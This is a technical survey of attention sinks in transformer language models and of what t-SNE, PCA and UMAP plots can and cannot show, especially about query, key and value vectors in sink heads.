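Several developers have adopted these designs. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Miller's post and the paper by Xiao and colleagues that named attention sinks. Su and colleagues report that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also has a learned term in the denominator, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 24 of the 93 layers in Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 use gated attention over the whole text, and the other 69 keep a running memory of fixed size.

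A built-in alternative doesn't guarantee that the sink disappears, since gpt-oss has one and still shows first-token sinks. These designs are also hard to add to a finished model. According to Su and colleagues, gates and learned biases require training from scratch, which is one reason older models keep their sinks.

### Do models without sinks handle long texts better?

The best evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who extended the context length of two models, one with gates and one without. Both had been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The researchers trained them on another 80 billion tokens in sequences of about 32,000 (32k), then used YaRN, which rescales the position encoding, to extend their range to 128k without further training. They scored both models on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and related tasks in long texts.

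| Text length | Without gate | With gate | Without gate, after YaRN | With gate, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 16k | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32k | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64k | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128k | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

At 32k, the longest length used in training, the gated and ungated models perform almost equally, so sending nearly half of the attention to one token does not seem to hurt performance much at that length. The gated model does better only after YaRN stretches the position encoding, and it then does better even at lengths the ungated model had handled well before. Its advantage therefore comes from tolerating the stretched encoding rather than from reading long texts better in general.

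Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relies on its sinks to regulate attention, and that the sinks cannot adapt when YaRN changes the position encoding. This is plausible, because a sink depends on the alignment between queries and one key, and the position encoding rotates both. But the gated model differs from the ungated one in more than its sinks, and the paper doesn't report how attention to the first token changed under YaRN. Applying YaRN to a model that loses its sinks in another way, such as with sigmoid attention, would help test the explanation. If that model also withstood YaRN, the sinks would be the likely cause of the ungated model's decline.

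Many models find facts near the beginning or end of a text more easily than facts in the middle, and removing sinks might also reduce this position bias. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* concludes that sinks and position bias are independent, partly because its gated model had weaker sinks but a stronger bias towards the end of the text. The paper's figures for that bias are inconsistent. In its prose, recall rises from about 22% in the first tenth of the text to 50% in the last, but in a table it is 35.7% for the first quarter and 35.9% for the last. Recall in these small models was also barely above the 25% that a model would get by naming any of the values in the text.

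No measurements exist yet for the longest contexts. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens, but its technical report includes only benchmark scores and no attention figures. The published measurements for gated attention stop at 128k tokens.

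## What does t-SNE preserve, and what does it lose?

Sun and colleagues illustrate their account of sink heads with a t-SNE plot, and several other papers on sinks contain similar plots. t-SNE is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, and it gives little weight to the distances between points that aren't neighbours. A plot can therefore separate real groups but misrepresent their sizes, the distances between them, or how extreme a single point is.

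### How the algorithm places the points

The method of van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, starts by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. For two data points $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

This is a softmax with negative squared distances in place of query-key scores, so the nearest points get the most weight.

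The width $\sigma_i$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Users choose a perplexity, and the algorithm then searches for the width at which

$$2^{H(P_i)} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_{j} p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity is an effective number of neighbours, just as the entropy of attention weights gives an effective number of tokens. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. t-SNE gives each point its own Gaussian width, so a point in a sparse region has as many effective neighbours as one in a dense region. This evens out the sizes of clusters. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows a plot of two clusters that look about the same size, although one was ten times as spread out as the other in the original data.

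The algorithm then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points. For the positions $y_i$ on the plane, it uses a different similarity:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE uses a Gaussian to measure similarity in the data but $1/(1+d^2)$ in the plot, because a plane has less room to keep points apart. Eleven points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian in the plot too, which crushed moderately distant points together in the middle. The new formula falls off much more slowly. Similarity drops to 1% of its maximum at a distance of 2.1 units under the Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$ and 9.9 units under $1/(1+d^2)$, so moderate differences in the data can become wide gaps in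 the plot.

Finally, the algorithm moves the points to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This measure penalizes separating neighbours much more than putting distant points together. A pair of separated neighbours with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.0001$ adds 0.046 to the total. With the values swapped, the pair is distant but plotted close together, and its term is −0.0005. This second error raises the total only because it leaves less similarity for other pairs.

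The gradient for each point is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{(p_{ij}-q_{ij})(y_i-y_j)}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

Two points attract each other if they are too far apart on the plane and repel each other if they are too close. The points usually start at random positions in a small area. During the first steps, the algorithm multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which pulls neighbours into tight groups. This is called early exaggeration. Different starting positions can produce different plots, because the forces balance in many arrangements.

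### When clusters are sure to appear

Two mathematical results explain why t-SNE so often finds real groups. *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proved that during early exaggeration each well-separated cluster shrinks exponentially fast into a small ball. The size of the ball depends on how much similarity the cluster's points share with points outside it. Two clusters could shrink onto the same spot, but Linderman and Steinerberger argued, without proof, that this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

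Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap by also tracking the centres of the clusters. They call a cluster visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the plane as either is from a point outside, apart from a small share of errors. Their theorem needs clusters that are round and well separated. For a cluster $\ell$ with a typical squared distance $b_\ell$ between its points, the conditions are roughly

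$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 \ge \frac{b_\ell}{1+\gamma} \ \text{(same cluster)}, \qquad \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 \ge (1+\gamma\ln n)\max(b_\ell, b_{\ell'}) \ \text{(different clusters)}$$

Each point must also have at least 51% of its own cluster within a squared distance of $b_\ell$, and no cluster may be very small. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 1,000 points, distances between clusters must be about 30% larger than typical distances within them.

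That requirement is modest in high dimensions. Round Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions have a radius of about $d^{1/2}$, but it is enough for their centres to be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. In 2,000 dimensions, the radius is about 44.7 and the separation about 6.7. Arora and colleagues also plotted ten Gaussian clusters whose centres were half a radius apart. t-SNE separated them, while PCA, which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, merged them.

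The guarantee covers the plot at the end of early exaggeration, with a multiplier that grows in proportion to the number of points. Standard software uses a multiplier of 12, then removes it and keeps optimizing. In the experiments in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026), the final plot differed considerably from the one at the end of early exaggeration, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover the plots that people publish.

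t-SNE can also show clusters in data that has none. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and the t-SNE plot showed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2.

### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, asked the reverse question, what a clustered plot implies about the data. Their main argument uses the fact that a softmax doesn't change when all its scores shift by the same amount. In t-SNE the scores come from squared distances, so adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance has no effect on $p_{j|i}$:

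$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$. The possible plots therefore stay the same too.

The strength of the clusters does change. Bergam and colleagues measure it with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all points. In the following example with two clusters, all distances within a cluster are equal, and all distances between points in different clusters are equal.

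| | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 99 added to every squared distance | 10 | 10.15 | 0.015 |

Both datasets give identical t-SNE plots, although in the second, points in different clusters are only 1.5% farther apart than points in the same cluster. Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset's silhouette score can be reduced by any factor without changing its t-SNE plot, whatever the perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

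The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours as before. The groups in its plot correspond to a real pattern in the data, but the plot doesn't show how strong that pattern is. t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance. This can help when the constant comes from random noise, which adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance if it is spread thinly over very many dimensions. But t-SNE also ignores the constant when it reflects real differences between the points, and the plot doesn't show which case applies.

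When the distances between points are all nearly equal, small changes to them can greatly change the t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two plots t-SNE can produce can come from datasets whose squared distances agree to within any chosen percentage. They started from 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by about 1%, and got very different plots. They designed the changes to have this effect, so ordinary noise of 1% won't necessarily do the same.

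Li and Mossel found that, for exactly equidistant points, the best solution puts every point in the same place. All the $p_{ij}$ are equal, and with more than three points, the $q_{ij}$ can all be equal only if the positions are identical. They prove a similar result for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, where nearly all the points end up in a tiny region of the plot. But that theorem assumes a fixed $\sigma_i$. When distances are nearly equal, a fixed width gives each point almost $n-1$ effective neighbours, far more than the usual 5 to 50, so we can conclude little from it about plots with ordinary settings.

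### Why outliers move inwards

An outlier is far from everything, but its neighbour probabilities still sum to 1. After averaging, its similarities to all other points add up to at least $1/2n$. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced this minimum on purpose, because otherwise an outlier would have almost no influence on the objective t-SNE minimizes and could land anywhere in the plot.

The similarities on the plane have no such minimum. Suppose a plot has 1,000 points, with 999 of them in a region 10 units across and the last one 100 units from its nearest neighbour. That point's total similarity is at least 0.0005 in the data, but at most about 0.00001 on the plane, which is some fifty times too small. The attraction therefore outweighs the repulsion and pulls the point inwards.

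Bergam and colleagues use this to derive a limit on how far an outlier can be separated from the other points in any stable plot, meaning one in which all the forces balance. They measure the separation as the width of the widest empty strip between the outlier and the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points or by 1, whichever is larger. For large datasets, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 in a stable plot, however extreme the outlier is in the data.

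A point more than three diameters away would still look like a dramatic outlier, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out visible outliers. The experiments are more worrying, because t-SNE seldom gave outliers a value above 0.2 and sometimes placed them among the other points. In one test, 50 of 5,050 credit-card users were fraudulent and lay apart from the rest in the original 30 dimensions. PCA kept most of them separate, but t-SNE mixed them with the honest users.

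### How one central point can hide two clusters

In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clear groups. They then added one point at the mean of all 400, and the groups disappeared.

High-dimensional geometry explains this. If the points vary by about 1 in each dimension, the squared distance between two points in the same cluster is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each point to the mean is only about 2,000. The new point is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. The table roughly estimates how a typical point divides its neighbour weight at a perplexity of 30, if the cluster centres are 10 units apart (a value chosen for illustration).

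| | Own cluster | Other cluster | Point at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the central point | about 87% | about 13% | – |
| With the central point | about 26% | about 20% | about 54% |

The central point takes more than half of the weight, much as a sink token does in an attention head. To still reach 30 effective neighbours, the algorithm has to widen $\sigma_i$, and points in point $i$'s own cluster then get only slightly more weight than points in other clusters. The effect persisted in datasets of 5,000 points.

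Bergam and colleagues found a similar weakness in real data. They took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a 1,024-number vector from the language model RoBERTa. To link articles on different topics, they added 220 central points, each the average of one of two cluster centres and the mean of ten random articles. This halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the plot, while adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters intact. The central points were a deliberate attack, and a natural sample from a high-dimensional Gaussian has practically no points near its mean. But datasets that contain averages can have such points, and the outputs of an attention head are averages.

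No method could draw such a hub correctly on a plane. If a hub is a neighbour of many points that aren't neighbours of one another, a faithful plot has to put them all within some distance $r$ of the hub but more than $r$ from each other, and a plane has room for only five such points. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove more generally that for most possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows with the number of points. They call this a formidable barrier for existing methods, but the result is about random patterns, which real data may not resemble. The bound also grows slowly: if each point has 30 neighbours, it first rules out a plane at about ten million points. For ordinary datasets, counting the neighbours that a plot loses is more informative.

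### PCA and UMAP

PCA handles outliers and central points much better than t-SNE. An outlier adds variance, so PCA tends to show it, although many outliers can dominate the plot. A point at the mean adds no variance, so it doesn't change the projection.

The impostor can also mislead someone reading a PCA plot, because adding a constant to all squared distances changes only the scale of the axes. But PCA also gives the share of the total variance that each axis explains. In the two-cluster example, with 200 points in each cluster, the first axis explains 60% of the variance in the original data and 1.7% in the impostor. t-SNE provides no comparable warning. Many people run PCA first and give t-SNE only the leading components. Bergam and colleagues found that this breaks the exact invariance, but that datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar plots.

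UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, also works from near neighbours. The main difference is that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes its clusters more compact, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025). In the tests by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP shared most of t-SNE's weaknesses.

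| Test | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant outliers | Usually remain distant | Often at the edge of a cluster | Often inside a cluster |
| One point at the mean | No visible change | Can destroy the clusters | Weaker effect |
| Impostor with weak clusters | Same plot apart from scale, but less variance explained | Same plot | Similar plot, with clusters in other positions |

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four real datasets. t-SNE preserved local structure best, while PCA and a related distance-based method preserved global structure best. PCA is more useful when two axes capture more of the variance. For a set of mouse brain cells, two axes captured 49.1% of the variance, and the plot showed the three main classes of cells. For 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, two axes captured only 6.6%, and the PCA plot was a blur, whereas the t-SNE plot showed recognizable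 topics down to individual countries.

t-SNE and UMAP can also separate groups that are continuous in reality. In a set of 3,450 human genomes, the two methods formed clusters that correspond to populations. De Bodt and colleagues warn that a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one of the parents' clusters instead of between them. PCA placed people of mixed ancestry, such as many Central and South Americans, between the groups.

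### The dispute in biology

Biologists who measure gene activity in single cells use t-SNE and UMAP constantly, and their field has argued the most about whether to use them. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with those in the plot. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of their 30 cells. Changing the perplexity could also move cell types around in the plot or merge them.

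Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, to show how arbitrary t-SNE and UMAP plots are. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive even for exploring data, because users can't tell which features are real without doing the analysis that the plot was supposed to guide.

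In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result but objected that both of its measures concern distances, which t-SNE doesn't try to preserve. They added measures of neighbours and groups on the same three datasets.

| Measure, with 10 neighbours | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the plot are of the same cell type | above 90% | below 62% |
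| Neighbours in the plot are also neighbours in the data | above 15%, but below 40% | below 5% |

The elephant is clearly a much worse plot, so this part of the criticism fails, but the complaint about lost neighbours holds up. A plot that keeps 40% of the neighbours has a Jaccard distance of 0.75, so the two teams found much the same thing. t-SNE usually replaces a cell's exact neighbours with other cells of the same type, so the plot is good enough for recognizing groups but not for drawing conclusions about individual neighbours.

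The cell-type labels came from earlier cluster analyses, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. They agree with Chari and Pachter that the plots distort distances and are unsuitable for quantitative analysis, but still recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should check in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues take the same position, though the two papers share an author, Kobak.

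The remaining disagreement is about the silhouette score. Lause and colleagues found much higher scores in the plots than in the original data, and took this as a sign that distances in high dimensions are misleading. Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase exaggeration. Which description fits depends on whether the distance shared by all pairs of points is noise or a real difference, and deciding that requires knowledge of the data from outside the plot.

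## What can t-SNE plots of query, key and value vectors show about a sink head?

It is easier to tell which distances between vectors matter for an attention head than for blood cells or news articles, because the head's formulas specify exactly how it uses its vectors. The head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, and values only through a weighted sum that the output matrix then transforms. t-SNE uses distances instead, so a plot is informative about the head only where distances reflect these dot products and weighted sums, and they often don't.

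### Queries and keys in one plot

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool that plots a head's queries and keys together in two dimensions, using t-SNE, UMAP or PCA. The tool covers BERT, GPT-2 and two vision transformers, all now outdated. Each model has 144 heads, and each query or key has 64 dimensions. For the language models, each plot shows about 10,000 points from 200 sentences.

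Ideally, each query in such a plot would lie close to the keys it attends to. This would hold exactly if all queries and keys had the same length, but their lengths vary. In many heads, the queries and keys also formed two separate clouds. Yeh and colleagues therefore adjusted the vectors before projecting them. They added one vector $v$ to all the keys so that both clouds had the same centre. This changes all the scores of a query $q$ by the same amount, $q \cdot v$, so its attention weights after the softmax stay the same. They also multiplied all queries by a number $c$ and divided all keys by it, which leaves the dot products unchanged. For each head, they chose the $c$ that made distances follow dot products most closely, giving close pairs the most weight.

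They then computed the rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product in each head. A value of −1 would mean that a higher dot product always goes with a smaller distance. The average was −0.938 for BERT, −0.792 for GPT-2, and −0.873 and −0.884 for the vision transformers. These figures almost certainly apply to the 64-dimensional vectors before projection, because the tool gives t-SNE cosine distances as input. Distances in the t-SNE plot may follow attention much less closely.

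Even before projection, a strong correlation between distance and score is weak evidence about sinks. The 200 sentences supply about 5,000 keys, or about 25 tokens per sentence, so first tokens make up only 4% of the keys. Suppose those keys had the highest scores but lay farthest from the queries, while distance ranked all the other pairs perfectly. The correlation would still be −0.77, close to the GPT-2 average. GPT-2 need not resemble this extreme case, but a correlation over all pairs could be this strong even if distance completely failed to reflect the sink's high scores.

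The tool also showed that in many early-layer heads of GPT-2, the queries and keys stayed apart even after the shift and differed greatly in length. Averaged over all heads, queries were 4.59 units shorter than keys, while the difference in BERT was only 0.41. None of the experts whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed could explain this. By the argument above, the difference in length has no effect on attention, since a suitable $c$ removes it. It may still matter during training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that rescaling queries and keys in this way changes their gradients in opposite directions, so two versions of a model that compute the same function can develop differently in further training.

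Yeh and colleagues also noticed that many GPT-2 heads, especially in later layers, direct most of their attention to the first token. This surprised all the experts, although Vig and Belinkov had measured the pattern four years earlier. The paper's example comes from a different view in the tool, which draws attention weights as lines between words. The positions of the points in the t-SNE plot would not have been enough to establish the pattern.

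### A sink head beside an ordinary head

Sun and colleagues use a joint t-SNE plot to explain sinks, with one panel for a sink head and one for an ordinary head. According to the caption, the sink head's queries lie closer to the sink keys than to the other keys, "creating large logit gaps", while the ordinary head's queries are about equally far from both kinds of key, which prevents a sink. The caption therefore presents closeness as the cause of the sink. The main text describes ordinary heads a little differently, with queries more closely aligned with the ordinary keys.

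The interpretation of both panels relies on distances between whole groups of points, which t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve. In a plot with many queries, a query's nearest neighbours may all be other queries, and t-SNE then has little information about its distance from any key. The paper gives no perplexity or other t-SNE settings, and it shows only one head of each kind.

A better projection wouldn't solve the main problem, though, because closeness and attention can disagree even in the original vectors.

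### The sink key can be farther away

For a query $q = (1, 0)$, a sink key at $(3, 0)$ and one other key at $(0, 0)$, the scores are 3 and 0 without the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The sink therefore gets 95% of the weight, even though the other key is nearer to the query. Shifting both keys by $(-2, 0)$ puts the sink key at the same point as the query but leaves the attention weights unchanged.

| | Sink key | Other key | Logit gap | Sink's weight | Distance to sink key | Distance to other key |
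|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 | 95% | 2 | 1 |
| Shifted | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 3 | 95% | 0 | 3 |

The attention is identical in both rows, but the sink key is the farther of the two keys in the first row and the nearer in the second. The rows differ by the same kind of shift that Yeh and colleagues used to align their two clouds.

Expanding the squared distances shows what closeness leaves out. For a sink key $k_s$ and another key $k_n$,

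$$q\cdot k_s - q\cdot k_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert q-k_n\rVert^2 - \lVert q-k_s\rVert^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert k_s\rVert^2 - \lVert k_n\rVert^2\right)$$

The first bracket compares the distances and the second compares the lengths of the keys. Distance alone determines which key gets the higher score only if the keys are equally long.

In real models, sink keys tend to be short. Gu and colleagues found this in Llama-3-8B, and *SinkRouter* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the start marker's key is shorter than other tokens' keys across the layers. By the formula, a key that is shorter than the others and still gets the highest score must be closer to the query in direction. We would therefore expect a sink head to look as it does in Sun and colleagues' picture.

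A key can be close to a query without being a sink. In the earlier example, the query has length 15. The sink key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, while the other keys have length 15 and a cosine of 0.05. The sink key is 11.4 units from the query, and the others are 20.7 units away. If the sink key is rotated until it is perpendicular to the query, its score falls to 0, below the others' score of 1.0, so it is no longer a sink. It is still only 15.8 units from the query. A short key lies near the origin, which makes it closer to most queries than a long key is, whether or not the head attends to it.

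Cosine distance avoids this problem because it ignores length, but it still changes when the keys are shifted. With the same query, keys at $(3, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$ have scores of 3 and 1, although the second key points in the same direction as the query. Shifting both keys by $(-2, -3)$ moves them to $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, -3)$. The gap between their scores is still 2, but now the first key points in the query's direction.

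Subtracting the average key is one way to deal with shifts. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* does this before comparing the keys of image tokens with the key of the text sink. In the full-attention models with visual sinks, the visual sinks' median cosine similarity to the text-sink key was between 0.95 and 1.00, and in Gemma-4 it was between 0.56 and 0.87. Other image tokens had similarities near 0.

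Another way is to compute the dot products instead of distances. Guo and colleagues did this for one head in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The queries of all tokens were nearly perpendicular to every key except the start marker's. This is direct evidence for the alignment Sun and colleagues describe, though from only one head.

In trained models, a query's closeness to the sink key can also help predict how much weight the sink receives. Liu and colleagues compute the cosine between the current query and the first token's key before loading the rest of the cache. If the average over the heads that share this key is high enough, they assume that the first token would take most of the weight, skip the computation and use an output of zero. This made text generation up to 2.03 times as fast with a context of 512,000 tokens, at competitive accuracy. However, the cutoff had to vary with the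 length of the text. The weight on the sink also depends on the number and scores of the other keys, which the cosine with one key leaves out.

### Changing the axes

Shifting all the keys by the same vector leaves the distances between them unchanged, so any groups among the keys remain. Other changes to a head can rearrange groups, which is easiest to see with value vectors. If the sink has the value $(0, 0)$ and two other tokens have the values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the first token is closer to the sink. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 4 moves that token from distance 1 to distance 4, while the second token stays at distance 2 and becomes the closer one.

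| | Sink | Token B | Token C | Sink's nearest neighbour | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | B | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Stretched | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | C | (1.2, 0.4) |

The outputs assume weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the output matrix then divides the first coordinate by 4, the head adds the same vector to the residual stream as before, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But the sink now has a different nearest neighbour, and t-SNE is designed mainly to preserve nearest neighbours.

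For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ by $W_V M$ and $W_O$ by $M^{-1}W_O$ also leaves the product, and therefore the head's contribution, unchanged. In a head with 128 dimensions, a suitable $M$ can move 128 linearly independent value vectors to any other 128 linearly independent positions. A plot of a 128-token text could therefore show almost any clusters without any change in what the head does. With 5,000 tokens, $M$ can rearrange the points much less, because it has only 16,384 entries and the points have 640,000 coordinates, but it can still change some neighbours.

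Plotting the values after multiplication by the output matrix, the form that *Contribution Weights* uses, avoids the problem, because $M$ cancels there.

Queries and keys have a similar freedom in BERT and GPT-2. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every dot product unchanged. Yeh and colleagues use a shift and a scale, which they describe as two free parameters. In a 64-dimensional head, these are 65 numbers, 64 for the shift and one for the scale, while a general matrix and a shift have 4,160. Their plots therefore show only a few of the many equally valid pictures of the same head.

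Rotary position encoding, which Llama models use, removes most of this freedom for queries and keys. It groups the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. A change of axes must therefore preserve the scores at every angle. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves which changes do. Within each pair, we can still stretch the queries and shrink the keys by the same factor, or turn both by the same angle. A 128-dimensional head then has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The value vectors keep their full freedom because the encoding doesn't rotate them.

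| Change that leaves the head's contribution intact | BERT and GPT-2 | With rotary encoding | Distances that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one vector to all keys | Yes | Only after the rotation | Between queries and keys |
| Multiply queries and divide keys by one number | Yes | Yes | All between queries and keys; those within each group change only by a common factor |
| Change the axes of queries and keys | Any invertible matrix | One stretch and one turn per pair | All between queries and keys, and within each group |
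| Change the axes of values and undo it in the output matrix | Any invertible matrix | Any invertible matrix | All between values |

If several heads share one set of keys, as in newer Llama models, the changes to queries and keys must be the same for all those heads.

The remaining freedom to choose axes is still a problem for plots of keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the lengths, cosines and principal components of queries and keys all depend on this choice, even with rotary encoding. One of their examples is KeyDiff, which uses the cosines between keys to choose which tokens to delete from the cache. KeyDiff could delete different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

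Yao and colleagues accept the reasonable objection that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model. They reply that it concerns those particular weights and how training produced them, and that researchers have to find it again in other training runs before calling it more general. Sun and colleagues offer a general account of why some heads have sinks, but this kind of geometry from two heads is not enough to establish it.

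The paper also doesn't say whether its plot shows the vectors before or after rotary encoding rotates them. Only the rotated vectors enter the attention score, so the distance between a query and a key can reflect attention only after the rotation. But the rotation also separates similar keys at different positions. Two full stops at positions 5 and 14 may have nearly identical sink keys before the rotation and different ones after it. A plot from before the rotation is therefore better for showing that sink keys are constant, while one from after it is better for comparing them with queries.

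### Value plots leave out the weights

Yeh and colleagues left value vectors to future work because it was unclear how to show them together with queries and keys. Plotting the values alone is easy, but the plot doesn't show attention weights, so a token that gets half of the weight appears as one dot, just like a token that gets none.

In the stretching example, the sink's value is at $(0, 0)$. If the sink gets 90% of the weight and the other two values get 5% each, as in a sink head, the head output is $(0.05, 0.1)$. If all three get equal weight, as in an ordinary average, the output is $(0.33, 0.67)$, which is nearly seven times as long. A plot of the values looks exactly the same in both cases.

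Liu and colleagues examined cases in Llama-3.1-8B where the start marker got about 60% of the attention weight in texts of about 8,000 tokens. The other tokens got 0.005% each on average, and the highest of them got about 3.6%.

Readers can't infer a token's attention weight from the position of its dot either. *Contribution Weights* compared attention weights, value lengths and value directions across all heads of Llama-3.1-8B and found that they vary largely independently of one another. Sinks typically have short value vectors, but a short value vector doesn't prove that the head attends to the token.

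One remedy is to multiply each value by its weight before comparing them, which moves tokens with little weight towards the origin. Mudarisov and colleagues study these products, $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, for the last query in a text. They tested whether the tokens with the highest weights form a separate group. These tokens were closer together than random sets of the same size, but the group wasn't compact, and many tokens outside it had similar vectors. Including the sink made the group even less distinct. Because the weights differ from query to query, this approach needs a separate plot for each query, whereas one plot of unweighted values can cover the whole text.

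### Islands of sink values

If one pools the value vectors from many texts in a single t-SNE plot to see whether a sink recurs, an island of start markers is not evidence of a sink head. Suppose 1,000 texts all begin with the same start marker. In any given head, the marker's value vector is the same in every text, apart from rounding errors, so the plot contains 1,000 copies of one vector, and they form a tight island. The same island appears for every head in the model, including heads that give the marker almost no attention.

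The size of the island is a poor guide to how much the copies differ. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE narrows the neighbourhood of each copy until it has about 30 effective neighbours, all of them other copies. Rounding errors can then determine which copies are neighbours, and t-SNE may draw these errors at the same scale as real differences between ordinary tokens.

The island's distance from the other points is also unreliable. The copies have almost no similarity to anything outside the island, so if the other tokens also have neighbours closer than the copies, little determines where t-SNE places the island.

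A t-SNE plot also can't show how short the sink's value vector is, because the algorithm uses only the distances between points. How far a point lies from the middle of the plot doesn't indicate the length of its vector. In GPT-2, that length also depends partly on where the model applies a bias. GPT-2 adds a bias to every value vector, and since the attention weights sum to 1, this adds the same bias to every head output. Moving it from the values to the output bias would leave the model's output unchanged but could make a short sink value long.

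### Could a sink act as a central point?

Short sink vectors are natural candidates for the role of the central point that destroyed the clusters in the experiment by Bergam and colleagues.

A short sink key can be fairly close to the mean of all keys and still point in an unusual direction, so two published descriptions that seem to disagree can both be true. Liu and colleagues report that the start marker's keys form a compact region close to the mean of all keys in a PCA plot. The survey by Su and colleagues describes sink keys as geometric outliers because their cosine similarity to the mean key is near zero. If ordinary keys have length 15 and their mean has length 5, a typical key is 14.1 units from the mean, but a sink key of length 5 that is perpendicular to the mean is only 7.1 units from it.

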